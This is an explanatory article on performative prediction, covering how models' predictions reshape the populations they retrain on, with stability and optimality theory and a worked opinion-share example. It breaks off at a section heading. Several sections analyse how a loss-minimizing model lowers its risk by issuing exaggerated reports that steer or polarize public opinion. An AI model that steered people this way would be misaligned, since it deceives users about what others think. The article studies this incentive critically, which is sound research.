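# Performative prediction: feedback between AI models and the populations they learn from

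## How can a model change the data it will be trained on?

Performative prediction is a field of machine learning that studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an act instead of describing one, as saying "I apologize" is itself the apology. Predictions can also act on the world. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2021), which was first released in 2020 and founded the field, gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank responds with a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Performativity is this influence of a prediction, or any other model output, on the outcome it describes.

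The effect matters most where developers retrain models, which means repeatedly gathering new data after deployment, fitting a new model to it and deploying that model. If the old model has changed what people do or believe, the new one learns from a population that the old one helped to shape. A bank's data concern repayments, but the data for a chatbot or a news feed include tastes and opinions, so where repeated retraining settles matters to the public as well as to the model's owner.

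### Train, deploy, respond, collect

Suppose a video platform trains a model on viewing records to predict how long each visitor will watch each video, then gives the best positions to the videos with the highest predicted watch time. Visitors watch what is in front of them, so a prominent video gets more viewing time than it would have further down the page. The platform then trains its next model on the new records, which seem to confirm the first model's predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use recommendations of this kind as their example of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

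Traffic forecasts go through the same four steps with the opposite result. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation system uses current traffic to predict that a small country road will be faster. Many drivers take it, the country road jams, and the trip records show a slow journey instead of the predicted quick one. This forecast is self-negating because the response to it makes it false.

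When a forecast can affect the outcome, whether it comes true is a poor guide to the model's quality. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates this with two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and a high score triggers follow-up care that may keep the patient at home. The prediction then looks wrong because the care worked. The other model predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient dies as a result, the prediction looks right even though it contributed to the death.

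### Forecasts that change their own outcomes, 1928 to 1954

Economists and sociologists knew about this problem long before machine learning existed. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he held that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He also noticed that the size of the effect depended on whether there was a single forecaster or several competing ones.

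The best-known term for this kind of feedback comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumor of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. He points out that predictions about people become part of the situation those people face, whereas predictions about Halley's comet have no effect on its orbit. His definition is narrower than current usage because the prophecy has to be false at the start. He also notes that once it comes true, the prophet can cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. He mentions the self-negating case, which he calls the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

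A public forecast can still be accurate when it influences the outcome, as two papers showed in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that might draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. Their argument is short when the published forecast ŷ and the resulting outcome R(ŷ) are both shares between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ = 0 and at most zero when ŷ = 1. If R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, the difference must equal zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true when published.

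If the vote does not change continuously with the forecast, a correct forecast may not exist. For example, if a candidate received 40% of the vote whenever the forecast was above 50%, and 60% whenever it was 50% or below, no published forecast would be correct.

Even with continuity, the proof shows only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know R to find this forecast, including how much people will believe it, and may never learn this. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, adds that under uncertainty a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

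### The distribution map

Machine learning took little notice of this work until 2020. Its standard theory assumes a fixed source of data. A loss is a number for how badly a model does on one data point, for example the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Risk is the average loss over a whole distribution of data:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z for a data point and ℓ for the loss. In ordinary training, the developer looks for the θ with the lowest risk, and the data distribution D stays the same whichever θ they pick.

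Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data distribution D with a distribution map, D(θ), which assigns to each possible model the data that the population will produce once that model is in use. A model is then judged by its performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is its average loss on the data that results from its own deployment. The parameters θ appear twice in this formula, so a model can achieve low risk in two ways. It can fit people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can change people so that they are easier to predict, which they call steering.

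Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 response function was meant for one public number about a whole market. The map can also describe responses to a machine learning model, which makes a separate prediction for each person. People may change their features (the model's inputs) as well as their outcomes, as when a borrower alters payment habits to get a better score from a credit model. The theory of performative prediction also does not assume that a perfect prediction is available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say this is why a performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, can differ from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest performative risk of any model.

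The map D(θ) is simple, but in its basic form it has no memory, so deploying the same model twice, years apart, must yield the same data both times. It also describes only change that the deployment itself causes, which Fybish and Susnjak call endogenous, and leaves out change from outside, which they call exogenous. For example, a hospital's patients grow older whether or not it uses a prediction model, so that shift is exogenous. The shift is endogenous if a triage model changes which patients turn up, or if follow-up care breaks the old link between symptoms and readmission.

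To separate a model's effect on the data from other changes over the same period, developers would need to compare the data with what that period would have produced under a different model or no model. Nobody observes that directly, and a comparison of data from before and after a launch includes the other changes too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that developers can sometimes recover the model's effect from records if they stored each prediction with its outcome. Randomizing some predictions helps. Recovery is not guaranteed if the predictions came from a smooth, deterministic function of the inputs.

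### Three routes back into training

A model can change its future training data most directly through a recommender system's logs. The platform records what users click and trains its next model on those records. Because the logs contain reactions only to what the platform chose to show, they can drift toward the model's predictions without anyone's tastes changing, so a shift in the logs is weak evidence that tastes have changed. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same problem in lending, where a bank that uses a model to approve loans later has repayment data only for the people it approved.

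Conversations with chatbots, and the ratings that users give the answers, form another route. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* set out the terms for consumer accounts in 2026:

| Provider | When chats may train models | What a rating does | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | Unless the user opts out | May send the entire conversation to training, even after an opt-out | Temporary chats; business and API data, unless the customer opts in |
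| Anthropic (Claude) | If the user's setting allows it; chats flagged for safety review may also train safeguard models | Stores the entire conversation for up to five years, with training among the permitted uses | Incognito chats, unless the user rates an answer |
| Google (Gemini) | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Sends the feedback and up to 24 hours of chats for use in developing its services and models, even with the setting off | Temporary chats and chats with the setting off, unless the user gives feedback |

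Default settings largely determine how much of this data developers receive, because many users never open the settings. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to decide whether to allow training, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Anthropic presented this as a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms permit training unless the user disables it. By September 2026 the practice was widespread. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists Copilot,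 Grok and Meta AI alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses, and Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

So this route is open at all the large consumer providers, but its influence is harder to establish. We can't infer how much weight a chat gets from permission to train on it, and King and colleagues found that the policies often lack essential information about the companies' practices. Ratings may have a disproportionate influence if developers use them to decide which answers a model should prefer. A user who has come to share a chatbot's view may well give a thumbs up to answers that repeat it.

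Public text is the slowest route by which a model can change its future training data, and no chatbot's privacy setting blocks it. People publish articles, posts and comments that a model wrote, or that express opinions a model helped them form. Developers later collect public text for pretraining, the early stage in which a language model learns general patterns from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists pretraining among the stages of development, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* names text, images and multimedia as training material, and Google's notice covers information from publicly accessible sources. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it a data feedback loop when model outputs end up in later training sets. Competitors can also train on text from the open web, so one company's chatbot can influence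 another company's training data.

### A running example

A small model of opinion makes it possible to follow the loop with numbers. An AI model tells the public that a share 1/2 + m of people hold some view. Without the model, the share would be 1/2 + b. After hearing the report, people partly adjust to it, and the share who then hold the view is 1/2 + p, where

p = a·m + (1 − a)·b.

The number a is the influence strength, the weight people give to the report rather than to their baseline view. At a = 0 people ignore the report, and at a = 1 they adopt it completely. The standard values are a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, which means a baseline of 60% support. These values are illustrative, not measured from real people.

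If the model reports 80% support, then m = 0.3 and p = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18, so actual support rises from 60% to 68%. The report overstated support by 20 points when the model issued it, but anyone who checks it against a new survey will find an error of 12 points. A report of 60% would have left support unchanged, since m = b gives p = b.

The formula closely resembles one in Perdomo and colleagues' example of predicting the toss of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For one type of coin, the chance of heads is 1/2 + μ + εθ when the model predicts 1/2 + θ. Replacing θ with m, ε with a and μ with (1 − a)·b turns their coin into the opinion example. Increasing ε leaves the coin's fixed bias μ unchanged, whereas increasing a reduces the weight on the baseline view.

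In this example, the distribution map takes m to D(m), a population in which a share 1/2 + a·m + (1 − a)·b answers yes and everyone else answers no. The next model trains on that population, in which 68% answer yes. The survey results would be the same if the public had ignored the model and its views had drifted from 60% to 68% for other reasons, so no one can tell from the 68% alone whether the model influenced the answers.

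The population's response to the report improves the model's score under squared loss. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. A report of 80% incurs a loss of 0.2² = 0.04 on each person who answers yes and 0.8² = 0.64 on each person who answers no. The model's risk is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28 on the baseline population and 0.68 × 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.64 = 0.232 on the population that has heard the report. The model is the same in both calculations, and its risk is lower in the second because eight more people in every hundred answer yes after hearing the report.

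## How does a stable model differ from an optimal one?

A report of 80% support has a loss of 0.232 on the population that has heard it. To judge whether that is a good result, the developer can compare it with the loss other models would have on the same population, or with the loss each would have on the population it would itself have produced. A model is performatively stable if no alternative has a lower loss in the first comparison, and performatively optimal if none has a lower loss in the second.

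### Two definitions

A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ_PS brings about:

Risk(θ_PS, D(θ_PS)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) for every model θ.

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

Risk(θ_PO, D(θ_PO)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every model θ.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives similar inequalities that differ only on the right-hand side, in the population on which each rival model is evaluated.

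By definition, an optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but neither property implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always 1 if the model predicts less than 1/2 and always 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever, so no model is stable, although a prediction of exactly 1/2 is optimal.

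The running example has both a stable model and an optimal one. Under squared loss, the best report about a fixed population is the true share, so a stable report must satisfy m = p. Substituting this into p = a·m + (1 − a)·b gives m = b whenever a is below 1. The stable model reports 60%, support stays at 60%, and the loss is 0.240. The stable report is the same whether people give the model a lot of weight or ignore it, because m = b does not depend on the influence strength a.

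To find the optimal model, count a yes as +1/2 and a no as −1/2, so that the average answer is p. The performative risk is then

PR(m) = m² − 2·m·p + 1/4 = (1 − 2a)·m² − 2·(1 − a)·b·m + 1/4.

For a below 1/2, this is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at m = (1 − a)·b/(1 − 2a). The standard values give m = 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, so the optimal model reports 80% and moves support to 68%. Its loss is 0.232, the lowest possible for any report.

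| Report | Support afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (stable) | 60% | 0.240 |
| 68% | 63.2% | 0.235 |
| 80% (optimal) | 68% | 0.232 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.240 |

The optimal report is very sensitive to the strength of influence, a. With the baseline fixed at 60%, the optimal report is 63% at a = 0.2 and 100% once a reaches 4/9.

### Responding to the population or anticipating it

Game theory can illustrate the difference by treating the model's owner and the population as two players. At a stable point, each is responding to the other. The owner has fitted the best model to the data, and the data are the population's reaction to that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as an equilibrium because, based on the data, the owner has no incentive to switch models.

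The optimal model is the one an owner would choose by moving first and foreseeing how people will react. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two concepts match exactly in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision, as loan applicants might. The comparison is looser in the opinion example because the public follows a fixed rule and isn't trying to gain anything.

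A developer who moves first has to keep the optimal model, even though it will always seem to need correcting when judged by current data alone. After the optimal report of 80%, a survey finds 68% support. A developer who fits a new model to that survey will report 68% and expect a loss of 0.218. But the lower report reduces support to 63.2%, and the actual loss is 0.235, higher than the loss from reporting 80%. Further retraining brings the report back toward 60%.

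Optimality is hard to verify. A developer can check stability by collecting data, fitting the best model to them and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. To check optimality, the developer would need to know what population every other model would produce, which current data generally don't reveal. Kehrenberg and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer stability; another is that developers can look for a stable model simply by retraining. However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, just beyond the point where retraining is sure to converge, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard, meaning that it has no known efficient general solution.

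### Why exaggeration lowers the loss

It may seem odd that a model can improve its score by reporting a number that is wrong both before and after people hear it. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain this by splitting the squared loss into two parts:

loss = (m − p)² + (1/4 − p²).

The term (m − p)² is the error of the report. The term 1/4 − p² is the variance of people's answers, which is largest when opinion is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees. In ordinary training the developer cannot change this variance, but here the report influences p and therefore the variance.

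The stable model has no error, and its entire loss of 0.240 is variance. The optimal model has an error term of 0.0144 but reduces the variance to 0.2176, so its total loss is 0.008 lower. In this example, some exaggeration always lowers the loss if people give the report any weight and the baseline isn't exactly 50%. Near the stable point, a small exaggeration of size d adds an error proportional to d² but reduces the variance by an amount proportional to d, so for small enough d the reduction is larger.

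Changing the loss function does not generally remove the incentive. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study strictly proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts when forecasts cannot affect outcomes. Squared loss and the logarithmic loss used to train large language models are both examples. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public. They show that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where the only honest forecast isn't optimal. They also prove that if the population's response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, an optimal forecast short of certainty is almost never honest. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors above 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed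 rule can bring the optimal forecast as close to honesty as desired if the forecaster's influence is bounded, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

In the running example, a learner lowers its performative risk by making people more alike, because people who agree are easier to predict. But when the model makes different predictions for different groups, it can make people more alike within each group while polarizing the groups. Perdomo and colleagues' coin example has two types of coin, one biased toward heads and the other equally biased toward tails. If we treat the types as two groups of people and use the same numbers as before, the stable model correctly predicts 60% support in one group and 40% in the other. The optimal model predicts 80% and 20%, which moves actual support to 68% and 32%. Each group becomes more uniform, but the gap between the groups grows from 20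 to 36 points, while support in the whole population stays at 50%.

### Bias, mean shift and negative feedback

Besides loss, Tsoy and colleagues measure a model's bias and mean shift. Bias is the difference between the prediction and the true average after people have responded. Mean shift is the difference between that average and what it would have been without the model's influence. In the running example, the stable model has zero bias and zero mean shift, while the optimal model has a bias of 12 points (80% against 68%) and a mean shift of 8 points (68% against 60%).

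The two measures can conflict. In one example, a company estimates how well its own drug works, and patients' belief in the drug strengthens its effect. The optimal estimate exaggerates the drug's effectiveness. Patients may benefit from the resulting placebo effect, but the exaggeration makes it harder to find the best drug on the market.

With negative feedback, as in traffic forecasts, the ranking changes. Tsoy and colleagues' rule is then p = a·m + (1 − |a|)·b with a negative a. Suppose a = −0.4 and, without a forecast, road A is the quieter of two roads 60% of the time. Ordinary risk minimization fits the existing data and forecasts 60%. Drivers respond, and road A is then quieter only 52% of the time. The optimal forecast is 53.3%, which leaves road A quieter 54.7% of the time. Ordinary training therefore shifts the average by 8 points, while the optimal model shifts it by 5.3.

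The optimal model moves the average less because a high forecast now pushes the roads toward an even split, where the outcome is hardest to predict, so the optimal forecast is cautious. Repeated retraining narrows the difference but does not remove it: the stable forecast is 54.3%, for a shift of 5.7 points. A learner that anticipates its influence can therefore change the population less than one that ignores it. An accurate forecast can also change people's behavior. To keep road A quieter 60% of the time, the model would have to make an inaccurate forecast of 40%.

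These results assume that people have responded to the model by the time the developer scores it. If the developer scores it before people respond, the optimal forecast for a single period is unbiased. Tsoy and colleagues find that bias reappears once the developer plans two periods ahead, because today's forecast makes tomorrow's outcomes easier to predict. If the developer plans over an unlimited horizon, the bias never fades.

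Their formulas cover one yes-or-no variable and a linear response. They argue that a linear rule approximates any weak enough response, and that the split into error and uncertainty holds much more widely. This is better evidence for a general incentive to reduce uncertainty than for any particular number of points.

### How far apart the two can be

In the founding paper, Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2·L·ε/γ of each other. Here ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model, L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the model's parameters change. In the running example, ε is the influence strength 0.4, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the two reports can differ by at most 40 percentage points. The actual difference is 20 points, which is within the bound,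 but 40 points is a wide margin for a number between 0 and 100.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that a stable model can be the worst possible one. In their example, the outcome z is always ε·θ and the loss is −β·θ·z + (γ/2)·θ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − ε·β)·θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to the stable point θ = 0. The performative risk is −θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the stable model's risk is 25 above the minimum, and this gap grows without limit as the range widens.

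The opinion example can behave in the same way. If the baseline is an even split and the influence strength rises to 0.6, the stable report is 50%. This report accurately describes a divided public, but its loss of 0.25 is the highest of any report. The loss is lowest, at 0.20, for reports of 0% and 100%, which describe the public as unanimous.

Miller and colleagues also asked when the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that a developer who keeps moving downhill will reach the optimum. A convex loss is not enough, because the population changes with the model. They require mixture dominance, which means that the population produced by an average of two models gives a loss no higher than that of a mixture of the two models' populations. The performative risk is then convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), where β limits how fast the loss gradient changes with the data. Mixture dominance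 holds for yes-or-no outcomes whose probability is linear in the model's parameters, as in the running example. There γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is a = 1/2, where the term (1 − 2a) in the performative risk changes sign.

This threshold is half the value of ε below which retraining is sure to converge. When ε is between the two values, retraining converges but can settle on a model far from optimal, as with θ = 0 above. For some kinds of response, the risk is convex however strongly the population reacts, but the stable model may still do badly. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, outcomes always average μ, but their spread grows with the prediction. With μ = 10 and a sensitivity of 1, the stable model predicts 10 and has a loss of 50, while the optimal model predicts 5 and has a loss of 25. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) weakens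 the requirements on the loss, but its main theorems assume that the optimal model is also stable. In the running example, this assumption holds only if the model has no influence or the baseline is evenly split.

The size of the gap in practice is less clear, since these examples are constructed. In Miller and colleagues' simulated regressions, two forms of retraining came close to the optimum at a sensitivity of 0.01 and made no progress at 100. In their credit-scoring simulation, retraining did noticeably worse, even at a sensitivity of 0.0001, than methods that search for the optimum. That simulation compared training runs rather than exact solutions, so slow training may account for part of the difference.

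### Lower loss and better outcomes

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, concludes from such cases that a good predictor must actively steer outcomes. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast when the forecast is 50% or below, and one point less likely when it is above 50%. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated (events happen about as often as forecast). But the outcomes are close to coin flips, and the loss is about 0.25, which is near the maximum. Always forecasting 0% reduces the loss to 0.01.

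This example understates how inaccurate steering can make a forecast, because the forecast of 0% is wrong by only one point, while the optimal report in the opinion example is wrong by 12. Oesterheld and colleagues take honesty as their standard because people cannot safely base decisions on a forecast that can be far from the truth. A low performative risk therefore suits a model's owner who wants predictable outcomes, but the stable model is better for users who want to know what others think.

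Neither stability nor optimality measures whether people are better off or whether their beliefs are true, because the loss compares the model's report only with what people think. The optimal model enlarges whichever side was already larger, even if that side is wrong. If the 60% are mistaken, the model raises their share to 68%. If only 40% hold a view and they are right, it reports 20% and reduces their share to 32%.

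Accurate forecasts can also differ greatly in their consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Under squared loss, the forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.09, although the bank will probably survive in the first case and fail in the second.

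Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, found that retraining for accuracy can lead to the worse outcome most of the time. In their game, a group avoids the risk of a disaster if enough members cooperate, even though cooperating lowers their own payoff. Suppose ten people fully trust the forecast and seven must cooperate. If the model predicts that seven specific people will cooperate, each of them sees that the group needs their help, the other three see that it doesn't need theirs, and the forecast comes true. If the model predicts any other number of cooperators, people soon conclude that their own help would make no difference, and everyone stops cooperating. From then on, the retrained model correctly predicts that nobody will cooperate.

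One reply is that the theory allows the loss to measure more than accuracy. Perdomo points out that it can also reward pushing outcomes in a chosen direction. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that maximizing accuracy already implicitly judges welfare, by assuming that people benefit only from being predicted correctly. On this view, the developer should state the social goal and include it in the objective.

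To steer a population toward good outcomes, someone has to decide which outcomes are good, and the learner has to anticipate how its model will change them. Miller and colleagues show that adding a loss term that depends only on what people do has no effect on the stable points, because ordinary retraining treats the population as given. Suppose the view in the running example is a harmful falsehood, and the loss includes a penalty of 0.3 for each person who holds it. Retraining still ends at a report of 60%, but the optimal report falls to 50%, which reduces support to 56%. The belief is now less common than it would be without the model, but only because the model understates its popularity by 6 points.

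The learner also needs a good account of how people respond. Góis and colleagues achieved higher welfare, with lower accuracy, by assuming that they knew how their agents form trust and make decisions. They reject deliberately wrong predictions as unethical, but note that several predictions may be equally correct, as in the bank example. A developer could then choose among them based on welfare without misleading anyone. The running example leaves no such choice, because 60% is the only report that comes true.

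## When does repeated retraining settle down?

Ordinary retraining ignores how people will respond to the next model, but in the running example it still converges to the stable report of 60%. If the first report is 80%, the next four are 68%, 63.2%, 61.3% and 60.5%. Each round shrinks the gap between the report and 60% to 40% of its previous size, because people give the report a weight of 0.4.

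### The convergence theorem

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way for a large class of models, provided that the data do not react too strongly. Their condition uses the sensitivity ε of the data and the curvature γ of the loss, as in the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. It adds the smoothness β, which limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. If

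ε < γ/β,

retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks at a geometric rate.

The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart. Deploying them produces two datasets that differ by at most εd. At the model that best fits the first dataset, the slope of the loss is zero on that dataset and at most βεd on the second. Because the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the model that best fits the second dataset is at most βεd/γ away. One round of retraining therefore leaves the two models at most (εβ/γ)·d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point, by the Banach fixed-point theorem. There cannot be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also move them closer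 together.

In the running example, εβ/γ equals the influence strength a, so the condition holds whenever a is below 1. But convergence can be very slow when a is close to 1. A report that starts 20 points too high comes within one point of 60% after 4 rounds if a = 0.4, after 29 rounds if a = 0.9 and after 299 rounds if a = 0.99. At two model releases a year, 29 rounds would take more than 14 years. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that, in general, the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1 − εβ/γ) near the threshold.

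The theorem also assumes that the developer finds the exact best fit to the whole population at each retraining. For models trained on samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining brings the model close to the stable point, but only if ε is below half the previous limit and the sample size grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### When the condition fails

Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the three requirements is not met. Perdomo and colleagues show this for the curvature requirement with the loss β·y·θ, which is a straight line in θ and so has no curvature. In their example, θ can range from −1 to 1 and the outcome y is always ε·θ. If the first θ is slightly above 0, the outcome is positive and the next θ is −1, which minimizes the loss. The outcome then becomes negative, so the next θ is 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small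 ε is, even though 0 is a stable point.

Retraining may still settle for a particular population when ε is too large for the theorem to guarantee it, because the theorem covers the worst case. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contrasts the linear response of the running example with one called reversion, in which extreme forecasts push the outcome toward an even split, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. In the notation used here, actual support becomes 1/2 + (1 − 4m²)·b. The sensitivity is at most 4b, so the theorem guarantees convergence for baselines between 25% and 75%. With a baseline of 80%, retraining converges to a report of 73% even though the theorem no longer guarantees it. With a baseline of 95%, retraining ends up alternating between reports of about 91% and 64%.

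Many real responses are discontinuous. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by Farina and Perdomo, describes Wisconsin public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Graduation rates jump at the cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can considerably change a student's prospects, and no finite ε describes the response. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same researchers, calls the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

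Better algorithms cannot fully make up for a failed condition. Just above the threshold, finding a stable model is computationally hard even with a quadratic loss and a linear response, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that any method based on fitting models to data may need exponentially many fits. These results concern models with many parameters; the running example has only one, so its stable point can be found with one line of algebra.

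### Strong influence and a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is the largest part of the outcome. He assumes that the average outcome is

αf* + βh,

where h is the deployed model's prediction and f* is a signal that does not depend on the model. The numbers α and β are the strengths of the signal and of the influence (this β has nothing to do with smoothness). Hardt's example is a video platform like the one described earlier: the outcome is watch time, f* might be a video's quality, and the prediction h affects the video's position on the page. The running example has the same form, with a in place of β and (1 − a)·b in place of αf*.

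Hardt adds a ridge penalty to the squared loss. The penalty is δ times the square of the prediction, so it discourages large predictions. The next model is then (αf* + βh)/(1 + δ). Each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges whenever |β| is below 1 + δ. A developer can therefore make retraining converge at any strength of influence by choosing a large enough δ.

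Suppose α = 1, β = 3 and δ = 6, and two videos have signals of 4 and 8 minutes. The first model predicts 8 and 4 respectively, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

| Round | Predictions with the penalty | Predictions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 |
| 1 | 4 and 2.9 | 28 and 20 |
| 2 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 88 and 68 |
| 3 | 1.6 and 2.2 | 268 and 212 |
| Limit | 1 and 2 | None |

Without the penalty, the predictions grow without bound and the weaker video always ranks first. With it, the ranking is correct from the second round, and the predictions settle at a quarter of the signal, or 1 and 2 minutes. But visitors then watch 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 minutes of one video and 8 + 3 × 2 = 14 minutes of the other, seven times the predicted amounts. Retraining has recovered the relative size of the signal's values across videos, called its direction, but not their absolute size.

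The resting point also differs from the stable point of the original loss. Without a penalty, the only stable predictions are −2 and −4 minutes, which are impossible as watch times and put the videos in the wrong order. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, extra regularization can remove meaningful equilibria, although the one it removes here was meaningless.

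Even the ranking is reliable only if the model influences all items about equally. Hardt shows that when β differs between items, each prediction settles at its own multiple of the signal. If β is 5 for the weaker video and 0 for the stronger one, the predictions settle at 4/2 = 2 and 8/7 = 1.1, so the weaker video ranks higher. This could easily happen on a real platform, where some videos depend more on a prominent position than others.

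Developers can also control strong influence by normalizing, or rescaling each new model to a fixed overall size before deploying it. This suits a platform that uses predictions only to rank videos. Hardt measures progress by the angle between the deployed model and the signal, and proves that the tangent of half this angle shrinks each round to at most β/(α + β) of its previous value. The direction therefore converges for any positive influence, unless the first model points exactly away from the signal. Normalization doesn't require an upper limit on β, which a developer needs to choose δ. However, convergence can be slow. In Hardt's illustration, a click depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, so the factor is 0.9 and reducing the tangent to a tenth takes 22 rounds.

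A developer who trusts the linear formula can skip most of the retraining. Hardt shows how to calculate both the influence and the signal from three successive models. In the running example, the reports of 80%, 68% and 63.2% fall by 12 and then 4.8 points, so a = 4.8/12 = 0.4. Each round therefore closes 60% of the remaining gap to the final value. The first drop of 12 points was 60% of a 20-point gap, so the developer can go straight to 80% − 20 points = 60%. This calculation gives a wrong answer if the influence or the signal changes between rounds.

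### Training on the whole history

Hardt's results require the population to respond in a particular way. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo avoid any assumption about the response by changing what counts as stable. They study no-regret algorithms, which update a model step by step so that their average loss eventually comes close to, or falls below, that of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard methods, including suitable forms of gradient descent, have this property. Suppose a developer keeps all the models that such an algorithm has produced and draws one at random for each use. They prove that this mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture brings about. The loss has to be bounded, but the population can respond in any way, including abruptly.

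In the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, ordinary retraining has a loss of 1 every time, although a constant prediction of 1/2 would have had a loss of only 0.25 on the same data. An algorithm with no regret cannot keep doing that much worse than a constant prediction. If the developer trains on all past data instead of the latest batch, each prediction is the average of all earlier outcomes, and the predictions soon settle near 1/2.

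The guarantee applies to the history of models as a whole, so individual models may keep changing, which matters to a user who sees only today's version. A stable mixture is also not generally optimal. Reaching one can take many deployments, each of which affects people, so Farina and Perdomo studied how few are enough in a later paper.

Keeping old data can also slow convergence when retraining would have converged without it. In the running example, a developer who trains on all past surveys reports 80%, 68%, 65.6%, 64.5% and 63.8%, because the survey that followed the first exaggerated report stays in the training set. A developer who uses only the latest survey reaches 60.5% by the fifth report.

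### Populations that remember

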